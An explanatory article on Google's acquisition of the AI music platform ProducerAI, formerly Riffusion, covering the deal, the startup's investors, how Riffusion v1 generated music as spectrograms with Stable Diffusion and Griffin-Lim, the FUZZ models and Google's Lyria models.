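# Google's acquisition of ProducerAI, formerly Riffusion

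## What Google bought, and how the deal unfolded

ProducerAI is an online platform for making music with artificial intelligence. A user describes a song in ordinary language, receives a recording, and can then ask for changes in the same conversation. The musicians Seth Forsgren and Hayk Martiros started the project behind it in 2022 as Riffusion. Google announced its acquisition of the company on 24 February 2026, and the platform has been called Google Flow Music since April 2026.

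Elias Roman, a senior director of product management at Google Labs, the Google division that builds and runs experimental AI products, announced the deal on Google's blog. In *ProducerAI*, Roman (2026) wrote that the platform was "joining Google Labs" and would be available worldwide with free and paid plans. Google had bought Roman's own startup, Songza, which picked music to suit a listener's mood or activity, in 2014.

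Roman's post does not call the ProducerAI deal an acquisition, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati (WSGR) published a notice the next day saying that it had represented Google in the acquisition. A Google spokesperson also confirmed the purchase to the trade magazine Billboard, according to Effingham Radio, a local station that relayed the story. The distinction matters a little because a large technology company can take in a startup's people without buying the startup. Music Business Worldwide's *Google acquires AI music platform* mentions a recent case in which Google brought in the chief executive and top engineers of Hume AI, a voice technology company, through a licensing deal.

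### The model and the application

Much of what happened to ProducerAI after the sale depends on the difference between a music model and the application around it. A music model is a program that has learned from recordings how to turn a request, such as a line of text, into audio. The application supplies the website, user accounts and library of finished songs, along with the code that passes each request to the model and the controls for changing the result.

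ProducerAI is an application that has used the Lyria 3 model to make music since the sale. Before then, it ran on FUZZ, a family of song models that the startup had trained itself. Because the application was separate from the model, Google could replace FUZZ with Lyria 3 and keep the rest of the platform.

A single model can also serve several applications. Google released Lyria 3 as a feature of its Gemini chatbot on 18 February 2026, six days before it announced the ProducerAI deal. Google's *Create custom soundtracks with Lyria 3 in the Gemini app* (2026) describes a tool that makes 30-second tracks from text or an image, such as a "welcome to the team" email. ProducerAI received a preview version of the same model. Google later offered a version for longer tracks to other customers as well. Google's *Lyria 3 Pro* explains that businesses can access it through Vertex AI, Google's cloud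 service for running models. They can also build it into their own creative tools and video platforms.

In *Synthesis*, an issue of the AI music newsletter Zinstrel from the week of the deal, Lawrence mainly argued that the surrounding application greatly changes how people can use Lyria. Lawrence described Lyria in Gemini as a deliberately limited feature for quick results, whereas ProducerAI let a user keep one track and alter its structure or instruments step by step. Lawrence noted that early listeners thought Lyria sounded better than FUZZ, but considered the new way of working more important than the change in sound. This was a commentator's early judgement, made before anyone had used Lyria in ProducerAI for long.

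Roth (2026) reported in The Verge article *This Chainsmokers-approved AI music producer is joining Google* that ProducerAI would use four Google models: Gemini for its chat, Lyria 3 for music, Nano Banana for album covers and Veo for music videos. Roman told Roth that the platform's agent, a language model that chooses and calls the other models for the user, would coordinate them.

Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, developed Lyria 3, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google just launched Lyria 3*. Google Labs turns such research into things people can try. On its website, Labs invites the public to use its experiments early and send feedback, and adds that "some experiments outgrow the lab". Its best-known products have changed names: Bard became Gemini, MakerSuite became Google AI Studio, and VideoFX became Google Flow, a studio for AI video. The site also lists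 Google Flow Music as "formerly ProducerAI". The startup's product thus went to Labs and now made its music with DeepMind's model.

### From hobby project to company

Riffusion began as a hobby. Forsgren and Martiros released it as open-source software in December 2022, and it spread quickly online. Unusually, the program generated pictures of sound and converted them into audio. MusicRadar's *Google's ProducerAI can create customized instruments and effects in your browser* describes it as one of the first AI apps to make music from text.

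According to *Producer*, by South Park Commons, an investment firm that backed Riffusion, Forsgren was a Princeton graduate with a background in molecular biology and global health. He had already founded two companies, Hardline and Yodel, and led product development at another, Shape. Writing for Google in May, Forsgren (2026) recalled in *Google Flow Music and Believe bring next-gen tools to artists* that the music project began with his and his bandmates' desire for a tool to "amplify our own creativity".

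The hobby became a business in 2023. That October, the founders announced $4 million in seed funding led by the venture capital firm Greycroft. By then Riffusion had a mobile app as well as a website. People typed or spoke a description of lyrics and a musical style, and got back a "riff", a short piece of song with vocals and an accompanying picture. Users had made more than 500,000 riffs, according to *Generative AI Music Startup Riffusion Raises $4M* (2023). In the same article, Forsgren described Riffusion as a new instrument "that anyone can play" and said the response to the hobby project had surprised its makers.

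The company then moved further into building models. The first Riffusion had adapted Stable Diffusion, an existing image generator. By 2024 the startup was sponsoring the annual conference of ISMIR, the international society for research on music and computing. ISMIR's *Riffusion* (2024), the startup's entry in the programme, describes a small San Francisco team of artists, engineers, researchers and musicians who "train foundation models for music generation". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that its owner can use to build many products. FUZZ came into use in January 2025 and could produce whole songs.

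In July 2025, about seven months before the sale, the company relaunched its platform as ProducerAI. The new name reflected that users now talked to an agent that acted as a record producer. At first the agent relied on the startup's own song model. People had to join a waiting list for access until Google took over.

Roth names the rapper Lecrae, the singer Anjulie and the pop duo The Chainsmokers among the artists who worked with the team to develop the product.

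### Who invested

Published lists of the company's investors differ. Music Business Worldwide reports that Greycroft led the 2023 seed round, with South Park Commons and Sky9 taking part. South Park Commons' own page about the company lists the other investors as Felicis Ventures and Spark Capital, and omits Greycroft and Sky9. The firm's earlier page, *Riffusion*, also lists Felicis and Spark, so the company's name change does not explain the difference.

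Business directories help only in part. VCBacked, which sorts startups by investor, lists ProducerAI under Spark Capital, alongside the October 2023 seed round. Spark may have joined that round without appearing in the press reports, but it is equally possible that the directory shows a company's last known round next to every investor, regardless of when each one invested. Coverager's *Producer.ai (formerly Riffusion)* records a single funding round with four investors and $4 million in total, but the two lists together contain five firms.

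Most likely, all five invested and each list is incomplete. The lists don't contradict each other, and South Park Commons, as a shareholder, would probably know who else held shares. The timing is less clear. If Felicis and Spark invested after October 2023, the company raised more than the $4 million it announced, and Coverager's total is too low. The $4 million is best treated as the amount the startup publicly reported, which may be less than it received in total.

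A smaller disagreement is whether The Chainsmokers were investors. Music Business Worldwide says the company brought them on as advisers at the time of the seed round, while the 2023 report on that round calls them both investors and advisers. Alex Pall, one half of the duo, praised the platform in the sale announcement as "truly crafted around the musician's experience". Pall knew the product well, but he was not an outside reviewer, even if he was only an unpaid adviser. If the duo owned shares, it also stood to gain from the deal.

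### What is known of the terms

Google did not disclose what it paid. Its spokesperson confirmed the purchase to Billboard without giving financial terms, and neither Roman's post nor the law firm's notice includes a price. The $4 million seed round doesn't indicate the price either, because it is the amount investors put in during 2023, not what the company was worth then or after two more years of work.

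The legal form of the deal is also unknown. WSGR names eight of its lawyers who worked on the acquisition but does not say whether Google bought the company's shares, merged it into a subsidiary or bought selected assets. A buyer of shares generally gets the whole company, including its contracts, debts and any legal claims against it, while a buyer of assets can usually choose what to take, perhaps the software and the brand, and leave most of the old liabilities with the seller. Because the company had trained its own music models, those liabilities could include claims from owners of the recordings it used. It is also unclear whether Google now holds the FUZZ models or has any plans for them.

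Music Business Worldwide reported that ProducerAI's full team appeared to be moving to Google, with some members going to Labs and others to DeepMind. Its source was a LinkedIn post by Kendall Rankin, a ProducerAI executive, which was a first-hand account but did not list the staff. Forsgren, who had been the startup's chief executive, certainly moved. By May 2026 he was signing Google's blog posts as group product manager for Google Flow Music.

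In *Producer.AI just became a Google Labs product*, Wieduwilt, who writes a newsletter on AI tools for musicians, puts the team at 13 people but gives no source. Google has not confirmed the number, though it is plausible for a company that called itself a small team in 2024.

The date of the agreement is also missing from the published accounts, which all use 24 February, the day of the announcement. ProducerAI was already running on a preview of Lyria 3 that day. Connecting a new model to a working product takes some preparation, so the two companies had very probably been cooperating before the announcement. Lawrence was struck that Google had gone from releasing Lyria 3 to building it into a full workspace in under a week. The engineering probably began before the release, which would make the six-day interval less remarkable.

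### What changed for existing users

Roth reported that ProducerAI would remain a standalone service inside Google Labs, with its own website, a free allowance and three levels of paid subscription. Google also dropped the waiting list, as Wieduwilt noted, and both writers say the service became available in more than 250 countries. That total must include territories, since there are only about 200 countries.

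Roman's announcement is an invitation to new users. It does not mention songs made with the earlier models or explain what would happen to subscriptions bought from the startup.

In principle, a change of model need not affect a finished song, because the recording is an audio file in the application's storage and plays the same way whichever model made it. But a user who wants to add another verse in the same voice may need the model that produced the first one, or a replacement that can continue from the existing recording. Moving accounts and files to a new system can also put old songs at risk, whether or not the model changes.

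*Producer AI Review 2026* (2026), on the blog of the software company Fast.io, says that users reported losing entire song libraries as the platform passed from Riffusion to ProducerAI and then to Google Flow Music, and that the switch to Google logins locked some paying subscribers out of their accounts, without refunds. These complaints suggest that some customers had trouble with the move, but the evidence is thin. The review summarises complaints by unnamed users, gives no number of people affected, and does not separate losses in the 2025 relaunch, when the startup was still independent, from losses under Google.

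## How Riffusion made music before the sale

The startup made music in two different ways before Google bought it. Its 2022 hobby model, Riffusion v1, generated a picture of about five seconds of sound, which a separate program converted into audio. The later FUZZ models produced whole songs with singing. The platform has used neither since it moved to Lyria. Forsgren and Martiros published the hobby model with its code and a full explanation, but the company disclosed very little about FUZZ.

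### Sound as a picture

A digital recording is a list of numbers, or samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Riffusion worked with 44,100 samples a second. Nobody could pick out a melody by reading such a list, but the melody is visible in a spectrogram, which is a picture of the sound. Time runs across the picture, pitch runs upward, and the shade of each point shows how loud that pitch is at that moment.

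Forsgren and Martiros (2022) demonstrated this on the project's web page by converting a hand-drawn picture to audio. Two curved lines in the lower half became pitches, and four vertical lines near the top sounded like beats on a hi-hat cymbal. A vertical line sounds percussive because it covers many pitches at once.

To go the other way, from recording to picture, Riffusion used the short-time Fourier transform. This calculation cuts the recording into short, overlapping windows and measures how strongly each frequency sounds in each window:

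X(m, k) = Σ x(n + mH) · w(n) · e^(−2πikn/N), adding over n = 0, 1, …, N − 1

Here x is the recording, m is the window number, and H is the number of samples between the starts of consecutive windows. The curve w fades each window in and out so that the cut edges don't add false frequencies. The last factor is a pure wave that completes k cycles in N samples. If the recording contains a wave at that frequency, the products add up to a large total. Otherwise the positive and negative products cancel to nearly zero.

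According to the release notes for version 0.3 of Riffusion's code, each window lasted 100 milliseconds and began 10 milliseconds (441 samples) after the one before. The program padded each window with silence to 400 milliseconds, which makes N 17,640 and puts neighbouring frequencies 2.5 hertz (Hz, or vibrations per second) apart. Orchestras tune to an A at 440 Hz, which therefore falls at k = 176.

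A shorter window shows more precisely when a sound happens but less precisely what its pitch is, according to Macaulay Library's *From Sound to Images, Part 1* (2021), a guide to making spectrograms of birdsong. Riffusion's 100-millisecond window could separate steady tones roughly 10 Hz apart, but it spread a drum hit across several columns. Starting the windows closer together adds columns without showing pitch more precisely, according to the documentation of librosa, a software library for analysing audio.

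The transform yields about 4,000 frequencies below Riffusion's upper limit of 10,000 Hz, and the picture had only 512 rows. Riffusion therefore grouped the frequencies by the mel scale, on which listeners judge equal steps to be equally far apart in pitch. A Riffusion tutorial for OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running AI models, uses a common version of the scale:

mel(f) = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f / 700)

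For the 440 Hz A, f / 700 is about 0.629. Adding 1 and taking the base-10 logarithm gives about 0.212, and multiplying that by 2595 gives about 550 mel. The 10,000 Hz limit is about 3,073 mel, so each of the 512 rows covers about 6 mel and the A is about 92 rows from the bottom.

At that height a row spans only about 6 Hz, compared with almost 60 Hz near the top of the picture. B flat, the next note up from the A, is 26 Hz higher, or about four rows away. If every row spanned the same number of hertz, the two notes would be little more than one row apart, and most rows would cover very high sounds, which listeners cannot tell apart as finely.

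Loudness needed similar treatment because the loudest parts of music are so much louder than the quietest. The code in the OpenVINO tutorial shows that each pixel stored the fourth root of the amplitude, with darker pixels for louder sounds. A sound with one ten-thousandth of the maximum amplitude was therefore still visible, a tenth of the way from the lightest shade to the darkest.

### Adapting an image generator

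Forsgren and Martiros used an existing model, Stable Diffusion v1.5, to draw these pictures. They fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on a smaller collection of spectrograms made from short audio clips, each with a text description. They kept the model's design unchanged and handled all audio processing outside it.

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model: it generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The model acquires this ability from real images that the training program has deliberately spoiled. For each example, the program mixes an image with random noise:

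noisy image = √a · clean image + √(1 − a) · noise

The image is almost intact when a is close to 1 and almost entirely noise when a is close to 0. The network receives the noisy image, the caption and the noise level, and predicts the noise. The program compares the prediction with the noise it added and adjusts the network to reduce the error. After many examples at all noise levels, the network can estimate what to remove from pure noise to produce an image that fits a caption.

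Stable Diffusion performs these steps on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, because working on every pixel would take a lot of memory and computing time. A 512 by 512 picture with three colour values per pixel contains 786,432 numbers. Its latent contains 16,384, arranged in a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell. A separate part of the model, the decoder, expands the finished latent into a full picture.

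An image generator can learn to produce spectrograms because they have regular visual patterns. A steady beat appears as evenly spaced vertical marks, and a held note as a horizontal line with fainter lines above it. According to Forsgren and Martiros, in *Riffusion v1 Model*, Stable Diffusion's original training on captioned images from the web also gave it an understanding of language that included musical concepts. They left its text encoder, CLIP, unchanged. CLIP converts a prompt into numbers and gives related words similar values, so a prompt could work even if some of its words never appeared in the spectrogram captions. The two founders did not name the recordings those captions described.

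When a user typed a prompt such as "funk bassline with a jazzy saxophone solo", one of the founders' examples, CLIP converted the words into numbers, and the program filled a latent with random noise. The network then predicted the noise, guided by the prompt, and the program removed part of it. This cycle ran 50 times by default, though the OpenVINO example uses 20. The decoder then expanded the result into a 512 by 512 spectrogram. The user could also enter a negative prompt, such as "vocals", to steer the result away from unwanted sounds.

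### Recovering the sound

A spectrogram of this kind leaves out half the information needed to rebuild a recording. Each value X(m, k) from the Fourier transform is a complex number whose size is the wave's amplitude and whose angle is its phase, the point in its cycle at which the wave starts. The spectrogram records only the amplitude. Phase affects how waves combine, since two identical waves reinforce each other when in step and cancel out when half a cycle apart.

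Forsgren and Martiros left phase out because it is "chaotic and hard to learn". For example, a 440 Hz wave completes a cycle in about 2.3 milliseconds, so delaying a recording by one millisecond, which no listener would notice, shifts that wave by almost half a cycle. The delay hardly changes the amplitudes, but it shifts the phase by a different amount at each frequency. Two clips that sound the same could therefore produce very different pictures of phase.

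Riffusion estimated the missing phases with the Griffin-Lim algorithm. Before this could start, the program had to spread the 512 mel rows back over the original, finer set of frequencies, which is already an estimate. The algorithm then worked in a loop:

1. Give every point in the spectrogram a phase. The version in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, starts with random ones by default.
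2. Combine these phases with the amplitudes from the picture, and reverse the Fourier transform to get a sound wave.
3. Apply the Fourier transform to that sound wave, which gives new amplitudes and new phases.
4. Keep the new phases, put back the amplitudes from the picture, and return to step 2.

The loop improves on random phases because the windows overlap. With a 100-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds, each instant of sound falls within about ten windows, whose phases must be consistent with one another. Random phases are not. Converting them to a single sound wave averages the overlapping windows, and the phases of the resulting wave fit together better than the previous set. The OpenVINO code repeats the loop 32 times.

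Griffin-Lim chooses phases using only this need for consistency, without any information about how a saxophone or a voice normally sounds. The amplitudes in a spectrogram of a real recording fit a sound wave exactly because they came from one, but those in a spectrogram generated by a model may not fit any wave exactly. In that case, the algorithm can only find a wave that comes close.

### Playing for longer than five seconds

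With 512 columns of 10 milliseconds each, a picture held 5.12 seconds of sound. A three-minute song would need 18,000 columns, or about 35 pictures side by side. Fitting the whole song into one picture would stretch each column to about 350 milliseconds. A beat lasts only 500 milliseconds at 120 beats per minute, a common dance tempo, so the rhythm would largely disappear.

Forsgren and Martiros wanted endless music, so they looked for a way to join short clips. They could make a hundred clips from the same prompt by changing the seed, the number that determines the starting noise. But the clips differed in key, tempo and where the first beat of the bar fell, so playing them one after another did not make a continuous piece.

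To solve this, the founders started every clip from the same spectrogram, called the seed image, instead of from pure noise. (The seed image is unrelated to the seed number.) This technique, image-to-image generation, adds some noise to the seed image and then removes it, guided by the prompt. The beats in the seed image survive well enough to keep each new clip in time. The founders also made each seed image a whole number of bars long, so that its end led back to its beginning. Two four-beat bars in 5.12 seconds, for example, give a tempo of about 94 beats per minute.

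A setting called denoising strength controlled how much of the seed image the program replaced. In the usual implementation, it is the share of the denoising steps that the program runs. At Riffusion's default of 0.75, the program would add enough noise to require about 37 of 50 steps, then run those steps. At 1, almost nothing of the seed image would remain. The founders found that 0.75 kept most prompts on the beat, while higher values gave more inventive results but could quickly make the tempo chaotic. A MetaFilter commenter who tried the app in its first week preferred 0.95 because everything conformed to the preset beat at the default.

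The technique could also change the instruments in a clip while keeping its outline. The founders turned their saxophone riff into piano funk and a rock guitar solo into an acoustic folk fiddle. It worked less well when the prompt did not suit the seed image. They said that asking for a genre much faster than the seed image produced "poor, generic audio".

Clips with the same beat could still differ a lot in melody and mood, and moving from one to the next sounded abrupt. The founders therefore generated intermediate clips by interpolation, choosing points along a path between two others. They could keep the prompt and move gradually from one seed number to another, or keep the seed number and move between prompts. The model generated a complete clip from the slightly different starting values at each point.

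An intermediate clip could have its own riff, whereas a crossfade plays two recordings at once, one getting quieter as the other gets louder. Forsgren and Martiros made one 20-step sequence from the sound of typing to jazz. It lasts 1 minute 42 seconds, the length of twenty 5.12-second clips.

The web app applied the same method live. A user typed a prompt, and the music gradually changed to match it. If the user didn't enter a new prompt, the app moved between seed numbers to keep the music changing. To avoid gaps, the computer had to generate each clip before the previous one finished playing, so anyone running the app at home needed a graphics processor that could produce an image in under five seconds.

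### Where the method fell short

Several steps in this process reduced sound quality. The spectrogram stopped at 10,000 Hz, while young people can hear up to about 20,000 Hz, so the music lacked the highest frequencies of cymbals and breathy voices. The mel rows blurred fine differences in pitch, and Griffin-Lim added errors of its own. The MetaFilter commenter thought Griffin-Lim was the main cause of the slurred sound and suggested replacing it with a neural network trained to turn spectrograms into audio, as speech generators did. Synthtopia's *New Project, Riffusion, Applies AI Image Generation Technology To Music* predicted that larger collections and sharper spectrograms would greatly improve quality within a year.

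Listeners still liked the results better than these faults might suggest. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak et al., 2025) compared 12 music models. The researchers generated clips from sets of three tags covering genre, instrument and mood, and more than 2,500 people heard the clips in pairs. For half of the 15,600 pairs, the researchers asked listeners which clip they preferred. Riffusion v1 came seventh, just ahead of two versions of Meta's MusicGen and well ahead of AudioLDM 2, a later diffusion model designed for audio.

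Riffusion was far behind the commercial song generators Suno and Udio. Based on the published scores, Suno v3.5 would win about 80% of direct comparisons with Riffusion, and Udio nearly 70%. Most of the automatic quality measures in the study ranked Riffusion last, lower than people did, plausibly because they give low scores to poor sound even when a listener enjoys the groove. But the clips lasted only ten seconds and contained no singing, so the study did not test Riffusion's two greatest weaknesses.

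One of these was singing. The model could produce something like a voice, and the founders' examples include a "fantasy ballad" for a female singer. But a user had no way to give it lyrics, because the prompt described the whole clip and nothing in the system linked a particular word to a particular moment. Consonants were also hard to represent in the picture, because many last well under 100 milliseconds and a single window mixed them with the vowels on either side.

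The model also could not structure a whole song. It generated each clip from the prompts, the seed numbers and the seed image, with no record of what it had played a minute earlier, so it could not bring back a chorus or build towards an ending. Interpolation made the transitions between clips smoother but did not give the song an overall structure.

Riffusion started generating vocals before it had FUZZ. AudioCipher, a music software company that covers AI tools on its blog, described the first web app as an instrumental service and reported that the new site, launched in October 2023, added a generator that set lyrics to music.

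### FUZZ and whole songs

Riffusion publicly released FUZZ, as version 0.8, at the end of January 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Riffusion's free AI music platform could be the Spotify of the future*, it made complete songs from text, an audio clip or an image. BGR's *I found a free AI music generator* (2025) describes starting a track and going to make coffee, whereas the samples its reviewer was used to ended too soon. The reviewer thought the music sounded professional.

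Evan Knight of Riffusion listed the new features on the launch site Product Hunt. Users could upload and remix their own audio, and a tool called Ghostwriter produced lyrics for those who didn't want to write them. The service also offered personalisation, so its songs would better suit a person's taste as they used it more.

The company did not explain how personalisation worked. It may have added a summary of each user's favourite songs to their prompts, or adjusted the model for each user, which would have cost much more. It also did not publish a test of whether people preferred the personalised songs.

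New versions followed quickly. Lunar Boom Music's *Aiva and Riffusion Drop New AI Music Tools* (2025) reported that Fuzz-1.0 came out in late April and could swap stems, the separate parts of a recording such as drums or vocals. At the launch party, several musicians fed it snippets of their own music. Gazetteer SF's *Partying with the AI music generators* (2025) described one garbled result, which led someone to suggest turning down the "weirdness", a control for how experimental the song should be. One of the musicians, Max Vehuni, admired the detail in its house music. A songwriter at the party used Riffusion's models mainly to try out ideas for melodies and hooks. The company had invited these guests, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what most musicians thought.

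Riffusion released FUZZ-2.0 and took the name ProducerAI in July 2025, according to *Producer AI Review 2026*. Wieduwilt's *I tested the new Producer.ai AI song generator* also lists FUZZ-2.0 Raw, for more experimental results, and a simpler model called Classic. Users could set how closely a song followed the prompt and how much weight to give the lyrics. Wieduwilt made a death metal song and a country song with Latin influences. He thought the drums and orchestral instruments sounded artificial and the audio was worse than Suno's or Udio's, though he liked the conversational way of working.

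FUZZ-2.0 Pro was also available by October. MusicAPI's *Webhook Support & FUZZ-2.0 Pro* (2025) compares the model's sound quality to Suno v5's, but MusicAPI was selling access to the model and offered no measurements.

### How good was it?

The best-known claim for FUZZ is that it won a blind listening test. VentureBeat reported at the launch that FUZZ "outperformed competitive models" when all of them received the same lyrics and descriptions of the sound. Because the lyrics were identical, listeners could not favor a song for its words.

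The report does not name the competing models or give the number of listeners, the number of songs or the scores. It also does not state who ran the test or whether someone selected the best song from several attempts. These details can decide the outcome. *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a win rate depends on the models compared, the listeners and how they hear the music, which makes one-off studies hard to compare. Without such details, the result is only a claim that FUZZ beat unnamed models in early 2025.

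FUZZ-2.0 later ranked behind its best rivals, at least for music without singing. In May 2026 it was 16th on the *Instrumental Leaderboard* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, with a score of 998, give or take 23 points. Google's Lyria 2 scored 1000, which is practically the same, and Suno V5 scored 1137. That 139-point gap means listeners would prefer Suno V5 to FUZZ-2.0 about 69% of the time. The scores come from blind votes, and each model runs with standard settings, according to Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*.

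These results don't disprove the earlier claim, because they concern a later version of FUZZ, newer competitors and only instrumental music. For songs with vocals, the public evidence is mostly individual reviews. In *Forget Suno*, a Tom's Guide reviewer enjoyed the rhythm of a running song but found its lyrics random and the singing in a love ballad overwhelming.

### What FUZZ was, and what people have guessed

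The company called FUZZ its own foundation model but did not publish its design, size or training recordings. AICovery's *What is Riffusion* nevertheless states that FUZZ was "fine-tuned on Stable Diffusion technology", without giving evidence. Smith's (2025) *Riffusion Creates AI-Generated Music Through Text-Guided Spectrograms* presents Stable Diffusion v1.5 as the model behind the platform in November 2025, when the platform was running on FUZZ-2.0.

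The mistake is easy to make because the company kept the name Riffusion until July 2025, and the old model's web page still explained the spectrogram method. VentureBeat also wrote that FUZZ "builds upon" the company's work with image diffusion and spectrograms, which could mean that FUZZ used the same kind of model, or only that the same people applied what they had learned.

FUZZ is unlikely to have been a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion would have needed changes to handle 18,000 spectrogram columns instead of 512 and to sing given lyrics in order, and the resulting model would have had little in common with an image generator. FUZZ may still have been a diffusion model, since developers can train one from scratch on spectrograms of any length or on other compressed forms of audio. It could equally have generated music piece by piece, as a language model generates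 text, and the public evidence does not show which method it used.

Kim and colleagues add that FUZZ generated lyrics jointly with the audio, while two open models in their collection needed someone to supply the lyrics. But they used FUZZ through an API, which lets one program send requests to another over the internet. From outside, a single model that produces words and music together looks much like a language model that writes lyrics and passes them to a music model. Ghostwriter's existence makes the second arrangement plausible.

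The platform now runs on Lyria 3.5, which Google (2026) introduced there on 29 July. Riffusion v1 remains available to download, so anyone with a suitable computer can still run it and examine each stage. FUZZ has no comparable public copy, so a new listening test or a study of its design would need Google's help.

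## How Lyria, the model behind the platform, makes a song

Lyria, Google DeepMind's family of music models, replaced FUZZ when ProducerAI joined Google. The current version, Lyria 3.5, turns a written request into a finished stereo recording of up to about three minutes, with or without singing. Google has explained in detail what a request can contain but has disclosed much less about how the model produces the sound, and two of its statements on that point appear to conflict.

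### What goes in and what comes out

Google's *Generate music with Lyria 3.5*, a guide for programmers using the Gemini API, has the fullest instructions for prompting Lyria. The simplest prompt is a sentence or two about the genre, instruments and mood. Google advises adding the tempo in beats per minute, the key and the structure, because vague prompts give generic results. The prompt can also specify a length, such as two minutes, though the song may not match it exactly.

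Users can paste in their own lyrics and label each part with a tag such as [Verse], [Chorus] or [Bridge]. Otherwise, Lyria writes lyrics in the language of the prompt, so a French prompt produces French words with French pronunciation. Users can also ask for an instrumental.

Timestamps control when each part of a song happens, a kind of instruction Riffusion v1 could not follow. In one of Google's examples, a one-minute song opens with a soft beat and the crackle of a vinyl record. An electric piano and gentle vocals enter at 10 seconds, a full band plays the chorus from 30 seconds, and the piano fades out alone after 50 seconds.

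Developers can also attach up to ten images, such as a photo of a desert sunset, and ask for music to match. Google DeepMind's model card, *Lyria 3* (2026), a short technical summary published with the model, lists text as the only input. According to *Gemini’s Music Generator*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the Gemini app converts images and videos to text before passing them to Lyria 3. The API probably works the same way, in which case the model receives only a written description of the sunset.

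A language model probably processes the rest of the request too. Google's *Lyria 3.5*, a page of specifications, lists a maximum request of 131,072 tokens (words or pieces of words). This limit, roughly 100,000 English words, is far more than any song needs but is common for a language model. Google's guide also says that the system plans the order of intro, verses and choruses before it generates any audio. It returns the lyrics or a description of the structure as text along with the recording.

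The recording is in stereo, with 44,100 samples a second in each channel. That rate can carry frequencies up to 22,050 Hz, while Riffusion's spectrograms stopped at 10,000 Hz. The sample rate only sets the upper limit, so a model can still produce dull cymbals within it. The API returns an MP3 by default, but developers can request a WAV file from Lyria 3.5.

### From Lyria 3 to Lyria 3.5

Google launched the first Lyria in 2023. Four releases in 2026 matter for the platform:

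| Version | Release | Longest track | Main change, according to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyria 3 | 18 February, Gemini app | 30 seconds | Writes its own lyrics; more control over style, vocals and tempo |
| Lyria 3, preview version | 24 February, ProducerAI | Not published | Controls for tempo and for the timing of lyrics |
| Lyria 3 Pro | 25 March, several Google products | 3 minutes | Follows requests for intros, verses, choruses and bridges |
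| Lyria 3.5 | 29 July, Flow Music; 4 September, Gemini app and API | About 3 minutes | Richer melodies, better lyrics and vocals, easier control of tempo and length |

In *A new way to express yourself*, Yawili and Hamed Torres (2026) wrote that the first of these was meant as a fun way for people to express themselves, not as a way to make "a musical masterpiece". One of their sample prompts is for a slow R&B song about a sock finding its match. At launch the feature worked in eight languages and was open only to adults. Google also added Lyria 3 to Dream Track, YouTube's tool for making soundtracks to short videos.

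Roman called the version in ProducerAI "professional-grade" and wrote that users could make "dynamic, comprehensive songs" with it, which suggests tracks much longer than 30 seconds. It was plausibly an early build of Lyria 3 Pro, which appeared a month later. Google named ProducerAI as one of the products using Pro when it announced the model.

Google's *Create longer musical tracks in the Gemini app with Lyria 3 Pro* (2026) dates the release of Lyria 3 Pro to 25 March. In April, Gupta and Miyara (2026) presented both the short and the long version to businesses in *Build music generation into your apps with Lyria 3 models*. An earlier edition of Google's developer guide, *Generate music with Lyria 3*, lists Lyria 3 Pro as the full-length model. Lyria 3.5 later replaced it in the guide.

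The replacement was only partial, because developers who want a 30-second clip still get Lyria 3 Clip, an older model that Google recommends for trying out ideas because it is faster. In the Gemini app, users can choose between short and longer tracks or start from a template, such as one for birthday songs, according to Google's *Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini* (2026). Google says tracks in the app can be up to three minutes long.

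Google says Lyria 3 was shaped by feedback from professional musicians, songwriters and producers who use its Music AI Sandbox, a set of experimental tools. Wyclef Jean used Lyria while developing the song "Back From Abu Dhabi". The producer Yung Spielburg used it on the score of *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a short film by Google DeepMind, and the DJ François K used it to make a song through repeated revisions. Google's announcements give no example of a feature that changed because a musician asked, so it is hard to tell how much influence the Sandbox had.

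### From noise to a song

Google DeepMind's model card describes Lyria 3's architecture in one sentence, which states that the model uses "latent diffusion, applied to temporal audio latents". This puts it in the same broad family as Riffusion v1, which removed noise from a compressed picture. Lyria 3 instead removes noise from a series of compressed audio frames in time order.

Google has not published the number of frames or denoising steps. Magenta RealTime, another Google music model, divides sound into 25 frames a second. If Lyria 3 used that rate, a three-minute song would have 4,500 frames, compared with 18,000 columns in Riffusion's spectrograms. A sequence of that length is short enough for a model to work on the whole song at once. Diffusion models usually refine every part of a song at each step, so they can develop the first and second choruses together.

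The last stage probably also improves on Griffin-Lim, the algorithm Riffusion used to estimate missing phases. The usual decoder for an audio latent is a neural network trained on recordings to rebuild a sound wave.

According to the model card, Google DeepMind attached captions to the training audio "at different levels of detail". This would help the model respond to both a three-word prompt and a long set of directions. After the main training, Google DeepMind fine-tuned the model on selected examples and used reinforcement learning, in which people or automatic critics score the model's output and further training makes high-scoring output more likely. The card lists these steps as safety measures, although developers commonly use the same methods to make results sound better.

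Google has not disclosed how Lyria fits the words to the melody. Users can set the timing of lyrics, so the model must connect each syllable with a moment in the song, but there are several ways to do that.

### The design Google has published

Magenta RealTime is the closest relative of Lyria that outsiders can examine in full. Anyone can download it, and *Live Music Models* (Google DeepMind's Lyria Team, 2025) describes each part. The model generates an endless stream of music that a listener can steer while it plays. It predicts the next piece of sound from what came before, much as a chatbot does with text, rather than removing noise.

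To make this possible, a program called SpectroStream first converts recordings to tokens. These are not pieces of words but numbers that stand for short stretches of sound. SpectroStream cuts the audio into 25 frames a second and describes each frame with a series of tokens, choosing each one from a list of 1,024 codes. The first token gives a rough match for the frame. The second describes the error that remains, the third describes what is still wrong after that, and so on. SpectroStream can use 64 tokens per frame, but Magenta RealTime keeps only the first 16 so that it can work fast enough:

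25 frames × 16 tokens = 400 tokens per second

Each token is one of 1,024 codes, which takes 10 bits to specify (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so the 400 tokens in a second of music take 4,000 bits. The original audio has 48,000 samples a second in each of two channels. At 16 bits per sample, the precision of a CD, that is 1,536,000 bits a second, or 384 times as many. A three-minute song would need 72,000 tokens.

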